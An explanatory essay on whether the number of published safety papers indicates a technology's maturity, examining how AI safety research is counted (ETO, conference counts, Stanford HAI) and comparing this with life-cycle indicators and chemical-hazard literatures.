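# Whether the Volume of Safety Research Shows How Mature a New Technology Is

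## Why a count of papers is read as a sign of maturity

Safety research is study, published or internal, that aims to find, explain, measure or reduce harm from a technology. Much of it appears as papers, which are easy to count, so people cite the number of papers when they argue about how well a new technology's dangers are understood and controlled. On 3 April 2024, for example, the news site Semafor published a column by Reed Albergotti about a new count of artificial intelligence (AI) safety papers from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO used a trained classifier to pick the safety papers out of a large database and found that they made up about 2% of AI research. That share makes safety research look scarce, but the column later gives the opposite impression, of 30,000 safety papers in five years on a technology that has barely begun.

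The 2% figure comes from ETO. Albergotti reports it as news, together with ETO's national figures: safety was the subject of 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and of 1% of China's. Then, under the heading "Reed's view", he sets out the case of the effective accelerationists, who believe that dwelling on the risks of technology does more harm than good because it hinders progress. He says they argue that the risks of AI are overblown and that 30,000 papers over five years "sounds significant" for something so new. He then asks how many papers on automobile safety people had written before Ford invented and sold the Model T, its mass-produced car of 1908. He asks this in his own words and doesn't attribute it to any accelerationist, though he may still be speaking for the movement.

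His own recommendation goes another way. He thinks lawmakers would accomplish more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI bill. Introducing the story to newsletter readers the same day, Albergotti (2024), in *A new study finds little research on AI safety*, called the gap "an indicator of how inadequate safety research is today". So it would be wrong to treat him as a believer in the Model T argument. (The five years are also really six: ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives about 30,000 articles for 2017 through 2022.)

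Anyone asking the Model T question expects the answer "hardly any", so a reader is likely to conclude that 30,000 papers make AI safety mature, though nobody in the column claims this outright.

### Three readings of one number

Most researchers who cite the 2% figure read it as neglect. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety and contrasted this with the vast resources going into more powerful systems. They called on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of respondents thought safety research should have a higher priority. But 2% is low only relative to some idea of the right share, and it is hard to say what that would be. *An Overview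 of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts the share at about 2% of papers at the top machine-learning venues and takes this as a sign of imbalance, but adds that comfort should come from making catastrophic risks negligible, not from the proportion of researchers working on them. The share of papers on safety does not by itself prove that AI is either safe or dangerous.

Accelerationists compare the absolute number of papers with the age of the technology and read it as a sign of early diligence. This reading has some merit, since thousands of people did study the hazards of AI before most of the public had used a chatbot. Other researchers also used their work. ETO found that the average safety article had 33 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. But citations by other researchers don't show that anyone building or running AI systems did anything differently. It is also unclear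 which technology "nascent" refers to. If it means generative AI products, most of the papers counted are about their predecessors, because nearly all of the 30,000 came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If it means AI in general, the technology is decades old and the number looks less like early diligence.

A large literature can also mean that a large problem remains unsolved. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) reports a significant increase in publications in the field since 2015, but judges most of the field's technical issues still open, including explainability (giving people usable accounts of why a system produced its output) and value alignment (getting systems to pursue what people actually value). Bengio, Hinton and colleagues give a longer list of open problems. They think it unlikely that these will go away as systems grow more capable,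 and do not know whether technical work can solve them in time. Tamlyn Hunt, writing in *Scientific American* and cited in Albergotti's Semafor column, thinks it cannot, however many papers are published, because any safeguard against a superintelligent system would be only probabilistic, which Hunt considers not good enough.

These readings can all be true at once. AI safety could have too few researchers for the size of its task, be further along than car safety was in 1908, and be stuck on hard problems. Telling which readings are true requires more information than the count.

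### Volume, share and two sorts of maturity

Part of the disagreement is over terms. The accelerationists' number is a *volume*, the absolute number of safety publications in a period, while the 2% is a *share*, safety publications divided by all publications on the technology. Volume can grow while the share stays the same. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated the count to about 45,000 articles for 2018 through 2023, but the share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research had grown too. For 2019 through 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's matching table for all AI research implies about 1.8 million articles, so the share is now roughly 3%. (Both totals are calculated from rounded percentages.) ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI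 in medicine from those years, more than three times the number on safety. Measuring research by counting and classifying publications and citations is called *bibliometrics*.

Neither volume nor share shows the *kind of research*, meaning whether a publication contributes a warning, an accident report, an explanation, a test, a remedy, a standard or a set of failure statistics. Bibliometric studies more often sort papers by topic. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers at three machine-learning conferences and lists 657 on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and 53 on monitoring. An interpretability paper might offer an explanation or a test, so its topic doesn't identify the kind of research. Topics do help show which part of a system's life the research concerns. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025)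 studied 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities and found that corporate work increasingly concentrated on the stages before release. By their count, only 4% of the corporate papers addressed high-stakes issues in use, such as medical and financial contexts or misinformation.

*Safety practice* is what designers, operators and regulators do to prevent harm. Its maturity is the degree to which they control known hazards routinely and verifiably, with measured results. The *maturity of a technology* is how settled its designs are and how widely people use it. A technology can be mature while its safety practice lags well behind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes one example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed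 antibiotics for sepsis. This made its predictions look good in testing but was useless in deployment, where the tool had to raise the alarm before the physician acted. The checks that should have caught this error did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the same lag across the industry. Safety benchmarks, company policies on responsible AI and government institutes are all increasing in number, but not as fast as deployment.

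Once enough people have used a technology for long enough, its *accident rate* is a more direct measure of its safety than any literature. This rate is the number of accidents or deaths divided by exposure, such as miles driven or hours flown. If it falls and stays low, under conditions that have not become easier, that is good evidence that somebody is controlling the hazards. But accident rates become available late and require agreed definitions of both the accident and the exposure. For a new technology, people therefore use substitutes, such as a count of papers, which anybody with a database can produce.

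### The inference as a question of evidence

Whether the substitute is any good depends on a comparison that the Model T question leaves out. A large safety literature supports the claim that a field's safety practice is mature only if such literatures are more common among mature fields than among immature ones. In the standard form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(large literature | mature) / P(large literature | immature)

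The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds are a person's odds before looking at the literature, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. P(large literature | mature) is the probability that a field with mature safety practice has a large literature.

A large safety literature may be only weak evidence that a field's safety practice is mature. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 250 of 1,000 fields are mature, and that 80% of mature fields and 60% of immature ones have large safety literatures. Then 200 mature fields and 450 immature ones have large literatures. Learning that a field has a large literature would raise the probability that it is mature from 25% to about 31%, so the field would still be more than twice as likely to be immature as mature.

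Raising the 80% to 100% would increase the probability to only about 36%. The number of immature fields that also have large literatures limits the inference more. Moving from 25% to an even chance requires a ratio of 3, and since no probability exceeds 1, at most a third of immature fields can have large literatures. Reaching 90% requires a ratio of 27, which lowers that limit to about 4%. If the two original figures were swapped, because researchers write most about hazards that nobody has yet learned to control, a large literature would lower the probability of maturity from 25% to 20%.

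The same invented numbers give more support to reading a small literature as a bad sign. If 20% of mature fields and 40% of immature ones have small literatures, finding a small one halves the odds that the field is mature, and the probability drops from 25% to about 14%. But readers have to decide what "large" means before they see the figures. AI safety in 2022 had a large literature by volume but a small one by share, so a reader who chose the measure afterward could get either answer from the formula.

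The accelerationists could reply that they are talking only about young technologies, and that 30,000 papers is remarkable for one of those. That is a fair refinement, but one still has to ask whether the young technologies with much safety writing are also those whose makers have the hazards under control. Early motoring, if it had almost no safety literature and poor safety practice, is a single example of an immature field with a small literature, which is very little evidence of how often immature fields have large ones.

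### Four links from the count to the conclusion

The formula first requires an accurate count of the literature. ETO says that no authoritative definition of AI safety research exists and that its figures are estimates. The figures also exclude articles published only in Chinese and all non-public research. Leaving out non-public research could matter more over time. Albergotti observes that big technology companies have published less since ChatGPT and mostly keep their breakthroughs to themselves. If so, the public count might fall while the amount of safety research rises.

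An accurate count of papers must then track knowledge that would reduce harm if people used it. The model in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates why the two can differ. It treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, and adding ln 2 to S halves the monthly chance of catastrophe at a given capability and pace of development. How fast S grows depends on the share of computing power a lab gives to safety research and on a productivity factor that, as Gan stresses, nobody has measured. In the paper's scenario, which rests on forecasters' judgments rather than data, the lab needs about 5.8 halvings to bring its final model under a set risk ceiling. That takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even with all its computing power on safety. If productivity is below 0.57 of the assumed value, 30 months of undivided effort is not enough. Two labs with different productivity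 could therefore do the same work, and presumably publish as many papers, while only one learned enough to get under the ceiling.

Knowledge also has to reach practice. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they want standards and policy to close the gap between the state of the art and the state of practice. Their clearest case is child safety, where they call the science comparatively mature and say the difficulty lies in standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that users can remove. More papers would do little for standardisation or adoption. In other areas the methods themselves are inadequate (they call AI auditing "still immature"), so practice falls short for different reasons in different areas.

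The argument also depends on what AI is compared with. Calling 30,000 papers a lot requires a *reference class*, a set of past cases to compare with the new one, and the Model T question uses only one. Other cases would lead to a different conclusion. In the same column, Albergotti notes that people often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and writes that, on this analogy, it is as if the government had left building the bomb entirely to private firms. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want to borrow risk-management methods from aviation and medical devices, but they hold that AI far exceeds other technologies in its potential to act autonomously, behave adversarially and cause irreversible damage. If they are right, AI could have many more safety papers than the car had in 1908 and still have fewer than it needs.

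## How AI safety research is counted

To calculate safety's share of AI research, researchers have to choose a collection of papers to search (a corpus), define safety, identify the papers that fit the definition, and choose a total to divide by. They have made these choices differently, and their figures for recent research range from about 2% to about 8%.

### Choosing a corpus

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) takes its papers from the Merged Academic Corpus, which it maintains with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The corpus holds records of more than 280 million scholarly articles, but according to ETO's *Documentation*, 51% have no abstract, so a program that sorts them often has only the title to use. ETO also warns that the most recent two years may be significantly incomplete, because new papers take time to appear in its sources. A year's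 total therefore keeps rising after the year ends, and growth up to the newest year tends to look slower than it was.

The corpus also changes. In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO reports that dropping the commercial database Web of Science removed roughly 7% of its publications. It found the loss fairly even across regions and fields, so their shares should hardly have changed. At the same time, it corrected its data on where authors work, and some national counts fell.

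In its count for 2018 through 2023, ETO attributed 30% of about 45,000 safety articles to American organisations, or roughly 13,500. Its newest figure, for 2019 through 2024, is 11,829. The number should have risen, because the newer period replaces 2018 with the much busier 2024. Revisions to the data probably explain most of the difference. Comparing the two figures would suggest that American safety research had shrunk, but ETO's newest table shows it growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

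Conference proceedings are a much smaller corpus, but a complete one. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears. It also leaves out rejected submissions, which are the majority, since the conferences accept 20–30% of what they receive. If reviewers came to like safety papers more, the number accepted would rise even if researchers wrote no more of them.

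### Defining safety

ETO had to write its own definition, which covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. Safety has to be the main subject, so an article about something else doesn't count just because it includes a short impact assessment. The definition includes research on robustness (whether a system still works on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability, alignment with human values, monitoring, testing and unwanted bias.

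Research on bias counts as safety research because of how ETO interprets the phrase "intended function". Unless there is evidence to the contrary, ETO assumes that designers don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. It therefore treats illegal discrimination by a credit-scoring system as a malfunction, just as it would a death caused by a self-driving car. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, so ETO excludes a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments. It also ordinarily excludes research agendas, most work on privacy, and arguments about which ethical theory AI developers should favour, but a method for making a system follow a given ethical theory would probably count.

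The Georgetown researchers chose not to limit themselves to existential risks, Albergotti reports in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Within the field, ETO found prominent clusters of work on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The 30,000 papers in the accelerationists' argument are largely of this sort, so a reader who takes "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes from advanced systems should expect a much lower number.

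Much of the disagreement over definitions concerns the border between AI safety and AI ethics. Juric and colleagues treated ethics and policy as branches of AI safety. The 2026 conference count puts ethics and fairness in a separate class and limits "safety" to work on frontier systems and misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Stanford HAI avoids the choice by counting "responsible AI", which covers both. A paper on gender bias in a hiring model is therefore a safety paper in some counts but not others.

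| Topic | ETO | 2026 conference count | Stanford HAI | Juric and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Counted | Separate class | Counted | Counted |
| Explainability | Counted | Interpretability only | Counted | Counted |
| Privacy | Mostly left out | No category | Counted | Counted |
| Public policy | Mostly left out | Counted | No category | Counted |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) also had to separate AI safety from AI ethics to compare the two fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with an existing set of 383 safety papers and added 1,397 more, mostly from the websites of selected labs and researchers, for a total of 1,780. They left out blog posts and papers on a single application,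 such as safe AI for power grids, and they acknowledge that their choice of labs may have biased the selection. The nearly equal totals don't show that the fields are the same size, since a longer list of labs would have produced more safety papers. The researchers also found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both fields, so some papers will fall on both sides of any line between them.

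### Sorting the papers

Early counts relied on search terms. Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches in the Scopus database until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, then ran the same searches in Web of Science and Google Scholar. This limits how many irrelevant papers get in but not how many relevant ones the searches miss. They dropped some topics, such as verifiability, because no search gave clean results. Even the 90% depends on a generous idea of relevance. *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical safety papers of any journal in their results, with 249, and "fuzzy systems" appeared as a keyword 929 times. Searches for interpretability seem to have brought in a good deal of ordinary applied machine learning.

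CSET instead grouped publications that cite one another into clusters, then looked for clusters related to robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what its objective should be). This method can find a relevant paper that never uses the word "safety", but it also brings in everything else in the same cluster. CSET counted only technical research and did not claim that its three areas covered the whole field.

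ETO trained a classifier to produce its current figures. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers relabelled 256 of these, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword and pattern matches, used them to roughly label thousands more papers, and trained a statistical model on those papers. Some of the rules used the year of publication. This could account for part of the measured growth, because a rule that treats recent papers as more likely to concern safety will find more safety papers in recent years. The size of this effect depends on how much weight those rules carried.

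The 2026 conference count replaced the rules with a large language model, which assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract. Its compilers published the model's reasoning for every paper and concede that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy.

Any of these methods will miss some safety papers and wrongly include some others. The share it reports is:

reported share = c × true share + w × (1 − true share)

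Here c is the proportion of safety papers that the method catches, and w is the proportion of other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. Suppose a classifier with c = 90% and w = 1% sorts 1,000 papers. If the true share of safety papers is 1%, the classifier catches 9 of the 10 safety papers and wrongly adds about 10 of the other 990, so the measured share is 1.9%. If the true share is eight times as high, at 8%, it catches 72 of the 80 safety papers and wrongly adds about 9 of the other 920, so the measured share is 8.1%, which is only about four times as high.

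The classifier is equally good in both cases, but more than half of the papers it labels as safety research are mislabeled when safety papers are rare, compared with only about one in nine when they make up 8% of all papers. A test of a classifier is therefore informative only if safety papers are about as common in the test as in the literature being counted.

ETO's test doesn't meet this condition. When its classifier marked a test paper as safety research, it was right 73.1% of the time (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety papers (its recall). If both rates held across all AI research, the errors would nearly cancel, and a reported 30,000 papers would mean about 27,500 real ones. But ETO drew its labelled papers partly from venues where safety research is common, and its published scores imply that about 31% of the test papers were safety papers. (This also makes the 75% agreement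 between labellers less impressive, since two people who labelled that many papers at random would agree about 57% of the time.)

The classifier labelled only about one AI paper in forty as safety research, so the true number of safety papers depends heavily on how often it wrongly gives other papers that label. At 79.8% recall, there would be about 37,600 safety papers for 2017 through 2022 if it mislabelled no other AI papers, about 22,800 if it mislabelled 1% of them, and about 7,700 if it mislabelled 2%. It isn't clear from the published scores which estimate is closest, though ETO acknowledges false positives.

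The conference count is less exposed to this problem. The language model classified only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety research in 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly labelled only about 0.3% of papers. At a similar rate, wrong labels would explain very little of the 2026 count of 999. Missed papers are a bigger worry, because 2019 papers on problems that researchers now call safety may have used words that the model did not associate with it. If the model identified safety papers only half as often in 2019 as in 2026, the true rise in their share would be about twelvefold instead of the reported 25-fold.

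### Choosing a denominator

ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives a total of about 1.2 million articles for 2017 through 2022. Dividing 30,000 by this total gives 2.5%, which ETO reports as 2%. Part of the apparent rise from 2% to roughly 3% in its newest data therefore comes from rounding.

These totals include many articles that apply AI to other subjects. Between 2019 and 2024, State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, published 1,834 AI articles by ETO's count, more than Meta or Nvidia. Leaving out the nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine would raise safety's share from about 3.1% to 3.4%. Someone concerned about chatbots could instead divide the number of safety papers by the roughly 130,000 articles on large language models that ETO counts for the same years, but would first have to exclude the many safety papers about other systems.

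National shares differ more than this. Safety makes up about 4.5% of American AI articles in the newest data, 3.9% of German ones, 1.5% of Chinese ones and 1.2% of Indian ones. (These and the company shares below are calculated from ETO's tables.) The Chinese figure covers only articles with an English title or abstract. In all nine countries that appear in both of ETO's lists of the ten largest producers, safety research grew faster than AI research between 2019 and 2024. Even so, the world share has risen slowly, partly because total AI research grew much faster in China and India, where safety's share is low, than in the United States.

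### Why conferences show a steeper rise

At the three machine-learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers has risen every year since 2021.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
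| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The three conferences have had similar shares, so adding the NeurIPS papers may not change the percentage much, but it will raise the count above 999.

Most of the gap between the 8.3% share and ETO's 3% comes from the years they cover. ETO's figure pools 2019 through 2024. In those years, 585 of the 31,566 papers the conferences accepted were about safety, or 1.9%, which is less than ETO's share. A lower share is expected because the conference count uses a narrower definition of safety that leaves out fairness and much of explainability. The conference share first exceeds ETO's in 2024, and its highest values come from 2025 and 2026, which ETO's data do not yet cover.

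Definitions have a larger effect on the trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used keywords to count responsible-AI papers at six conferences: the same three, the general conference AAAI, and the two ethics conferences. It found 1,521 in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 the year before. Security and safety was the largest topic with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency and explainability with 405, and privacy and data governance with 248. Some papers belong to more than one topic. Responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a share Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

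Between 2019 and 2025, safety's share of papers at the same three conferences rose about eighteenfold by one count, while responsible AI's share stayed level by the other. Both counts could be right. Research on fairness, explainability and privacy was already well established in 2019, while red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and the safe training of language models were still small. If the newer topics' share grew and the older ones' fell, the combined share could have stayed level.

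Keywords may also explain some of the difference. Stanford HAI's method classed only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES as responsible AI, though both conferences exist for work of this kind. The keywords probably miss many relevant papers, even if some papers at these conferences fall outside Stanford HAI's topics. If authors have changed their vocabulary since 2019, a search could miss more relevant papers in some years than in others.

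### What AI companies publish

ETO's tables allow a rough comparison of how much effort AI companies put into safety, based on their publications from 2019 through 2024. Safety made up 9.0% of IBM's AI articles, 7.9% of Amazon's, 7.1% of Meta's and 7.0% of Microsoft's, compared with 4.8% of Tencent's and 3.4% of Alibaba's. The American companies' shares are well above the world figure of about 3%. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety work attracts the most attention, published too few articles to make ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety research.

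Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to cover these two companies through their websites. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, then had a language model judge from each title whether the item was about safety. He fitted a curve to each company's results and found that safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

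The fall in safety's share at Anthropic may come from which publications Finke counted. A reader of his post pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which the count left out, and Finke agreed that a new version should add it. He also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to write more, which would lower safety's share without any cut in safety work. The analysis is weak evidence for ranking the three companies. The samples are small, and the companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do. Finke also counts a blog post and a research paper equally, which he considers the biggest fault of the analysis.

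### Counting people instead

A count of researchers avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what they publish. According to an estimate from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022, including 300 in technical research.

One count covers organisations known for safety work, with the staff of each estimated largely from their websites. The technical list includes 30 people at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. Such lists are easy to get wrong. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. The non-technical list includes 25 people at a Cambridge institute, but a member of the institute replied that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the risks of very advanced AI.

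A more serious problem is that the list covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and most safety papers now come from elsewhere. The conference count included a full-text search of the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found such links in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and in 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026, though it is estimated to have missed about a tenth of affiliations. The other papers presumably come from academics and company researchers who may work on safety only part of the time. The headcount therefore describes a community of specialists, whose technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744.

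### Research that nobody publishes

Counts of AI safety research leave out papers that companies keep private. This makes the volume of safety research look smaller than it is, but it can make safety's share of all AI research look either larger or smaller, depending on what the companies withhold. The odds that a published paper is about safety equal the odds for all papers, published or not, multiplied by the ratio of the publication rate for safety papers to the rate for other papers.

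Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 research projects concern safety. If it publishes three-quarters of its safety work and a quarter of the rest, 15 of its 35 papers are about safety, or 43%. If it publishes a quarter of its safety work and three-quarters of the rest, the share is 5 of 65, or 8%, although safety is still 20% of its research. If a company stopped publishing the methods behind its best models, safety would make up a larger share of its papers even if it did no more safety research.

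There is some evidence that safety's share of published AI research is higher than its true share, and some that it is lower. Another commenter on Finke's post argued that leading companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, though many still publish safety research, even when it is commercially useful. That would make the public share too high. But Finke reports that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have more difficulty getting permission to publish, and Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had decided for security reasons to keep most of its work private. Both would make the public share too low. Some safety work may also never become a separate project. In his Semafor column, Albergotti expects technology companies to argue that safety is built into the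 work they do, a claim that no count of papers could confirm or refute. ETO writes that it cannot know how much hidden research exists or how much including it would change its corpus.

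## Why safety literatures grow, and when their size is offered as proof of safety

Even an accurate count of safety papers doesn't show why people wrote them. Engineers write more of them when they are learning to control a hazard, but also when their whole field is growing, after an accident, or when a government funds the subject. Technology forecasters have used publication counts since at least the 1990s to judge how far a technology has developed, rather than how safe it has become.

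### Publication counts as life-cycle indicators

A technology usually generates publications on its way to market. In *Innovation forecasting*, Watts and Porter (1997) used this idea to develop technology life-cycle indicators, which match each stage of development to a type of publication. They used articles in the Science Citation Index as the indicator for basic research, articles in the Engineering Index for applied research, patents for development, and newspaper items for application. In an ideal case, the number of basic research articles on a topic would rise and then decline, and the number of engineering articles would follow a similar curve later.

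The scheme's fifth stage is the technology's impact on society. Watts and Porter assessed it by looking at which issues the business and popular press raised, rather than by a count. So even their method requires reading what people wrote to learn about a technology's effects, including its dangers.

Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested whether technologies really pass through the databases in the expected order. They searched titles and headlines for three technologies and noted the year when each first appeared. (Compendex is the successor to the Engineering Index.)

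| Technology | Science Citation Index | Compendex | US patents | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser cladding | 1980 | 1981 | 1993 | 2006 |
| Blue LED | 1975 | 1976 | 1988 | 1983 |
| Biodiesel | 1992 | 1992 | 1995 | 1992 |

Of the three technologies, only laser cladding, a method of coating metal, followed the sequence. The two exceptions show that the sequence isn't general. Järvenpää and colleagues suggest that it suits technologies that begin with a scientific discovery, but three cases are too few to establish that.

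Yearly counts also cannot establish what drives a field's growth, as *Deeper into innovation forecasting* (2015) points out. The paper supplements them with the number of different authors, their use of new vocabulary, and patterns of citation. The same kinds of data can help explain why a safety literature grows.

### Causes of growth and the patterns they leave

A safety literature can grow simply because its whole field is growing. To check for this, one can split the growth into two parts:

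growth in safety research = growth in the whole field × change in safety's share

Each term is the later figure divided by the earlier one. The same calculation can be done for money rather than papers with figures from Hansen and Gee (2014), *Adequate and anticipatory research on the potential hazards of emerging technologies*. They compared what the European Union (EU) spent on developing new technologies with what it spent on studying their hazards to health and the environment. Between the EU's sixth and seventh research programmes, funding for research on the hazards of nanotechnology (the engineering of extremely small particles and structures) grew by a factor of 2.7, from €30 million to €82 million. But the nanotechnology budget grew by a factor of 2.5, from €1.4 billion to €3.5 billion, so the share for hazards rose only from 2.1% to 2.3%. The extra money still paid for more research,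 but it is little evidence that the funders had become more cautious. When field growth is the main cause, volume rises while the share stays nearly flat, as happened between ETO's first two counts of AI safety papers.

Databases can add to the apparent growth. Järvenpää and colleagues note that part of the increase in the Science Citation Index comes from journals its owners have added. If added journals caused the growth, the number of papers on unrelated subjects would jump in the same year.

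Accidents leave a different pattern, with few papers before the damage and many after it, mostly about the kind of failure that has just occurred, as happened with boiler explosions. Slow poisons have no single date of disaster, so the papers build up over decades. Hansen and Gee cite early warnings about benzene in 1897 and asbestos in 1906 that researchers did not follow up until decades later. The known harms of asbestos grew to include asbestosis in 1929, lung cancer in 1955 and mesothelioma, another cancer, in 1960. In the cases Hansen and Gee discuss, there was very little hazard research until well after the harm was plain. A large literature of this kind is a sign of how much damage the substance did.

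Public alarm can enlarge a literature even when no harm has been confirmed. The World Health Organization (WHO) started its International EMF Project in 1996 in response to growing public concern about electromagnetic fields. According to WHO's Q&A page *Radiation* (2016), there was later less research on cancer and the fields around power lines than in the late 1990s, while the long-term effects of mobile phones had become a major topic. If alarm is the cause, newspaper coverage should increase before the number of studies does, and the studies should move from one device to the next as public worries move. A real hazard could produce the same pattern, since journalists sometimes notice one before scientists do.

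Earmarked funding should produce a rise in the number of papers a few years after the grants begin and a fall after they end, even if the hazard hasn't changed. Many of the papers will acknowledge the same funding programme, and many of their authors will be new to the subject. EU spending on the safety of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) was uneven enough to have had this effect. The EU spent about €200 million under its sixth framework programme, but the first three rounds of the seventh funded only one relevant project, worth €2.6 million. Later rounds may have made up some of the difference.

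Regulators can enlarge a literature by requiring tests before they approve a product. The number of studies then grows with the number of products submitted, and many of the studies have the same design and come from the applicants. *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues, 2015) quotes reviewers who found that most studies judging genetically modified foods as safe and nutritious as conventional ones came from the companies selling them or from those companies' associates. This doesn't make the results wrong, and it is reasonable for applicants to pay for tests of their own products. But each routine test is evidence about one product and may add little to what anyone knows about the others.

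In practice the causes overlap. An accident can alarm the public, and the alarm can lead to both a research programme and a new rule. The number of papers alone is therefore not enough to tell the causes apart. The order of events helps, as does a breakdown of the papers by topic, funder and author.

### Chemicals that researchers already know

Researchers also choose subjects because other researchers have already studied them. *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* (Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues, 2011) best measures this tendency. The researchers identified the substances covered by articles in 78 environmental science, public health and toxicology journals, using the registry numbers that a chemical database attaches to each article. They found 119,636 articles from 2000 through 2009 with 760,056 links to substances, or about six per article.

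The ten most studied environmental chemicals were all metals or metalloids. Copper had the most links, with 9,573, followed by lead with 8,926. Each of the top twenty chemicals appeared in 2,000 to 10,000 articles. Most had been studied for a long time, and on average about half of the articles with a top-twenty chemical in the title dated from before 2000.

Grandjean and colleagues then compared two groups of chemicals. The first was six notorious substances, such as benzene and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), that the European Environment Agency had used as case studies of warnings acted on too late. These had 8,267 links, an average of nearly 1,400 each. The second was thirteen widely produced chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered a high priority because so little was known about their hazards and people's exposure to them. These had 352 links, an average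 of about 27 each, but 242 of them belonged to 1,3-dichlorobenzene, and four of the chemicals had none.

The EPA's list made little difference. The thirteen chemicals had about 36 links a year before the agency published it, about 39 a year in the three years after, and 34 in 2010. Triclocarban, an antibacterial agent, was an exception, with 8 links from 2000 through 2006 and 35 from 2007 through 2010. A regulator's request for research evidently has a weaker effect than a legal requirement to test, and even an agreement to test can fail. Grandjean and colleagues describe how manufacturers derailed a voluntary American programme to produce basic toxicity data on 3,000 chemicals by making late, incomplete and poor-quality submissions.

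They explain the concentration by the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of prominent scientists to become more prominent. They argue that substances also stay prominent because they already are. There are practical reasons too. Laboratories own instruments that measure metals cheaply, supervisors suggest topics they know to their students, and funders can predict what a study of lead will deliver. As a statistical test, the researchers plotted the number of links against each chemical's rank, both on logarithmic scales. If all the literatures had grown at the same rate, the points should have fallen near a straight line. Instead the points curved, with the most prominent chemicals above the straight line.

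The evidence for inertia is stronger than the evidence that the most-studied subjects are gaining share. The ranking of the top twenty hardly changed over the decade, but their share fell by about 15%, because annual articles on them rose by 70% while the total number of links doubled. Some of the attention may be deserved, since people are still exposed to lead and mercury, and Grandjean and colleagues did not judge whether individual studies were worth doing. To detect inertia in another field, one could check whether the same few subjects keep their rank from year to year while subjects that regulators call urgent get almost no articles.

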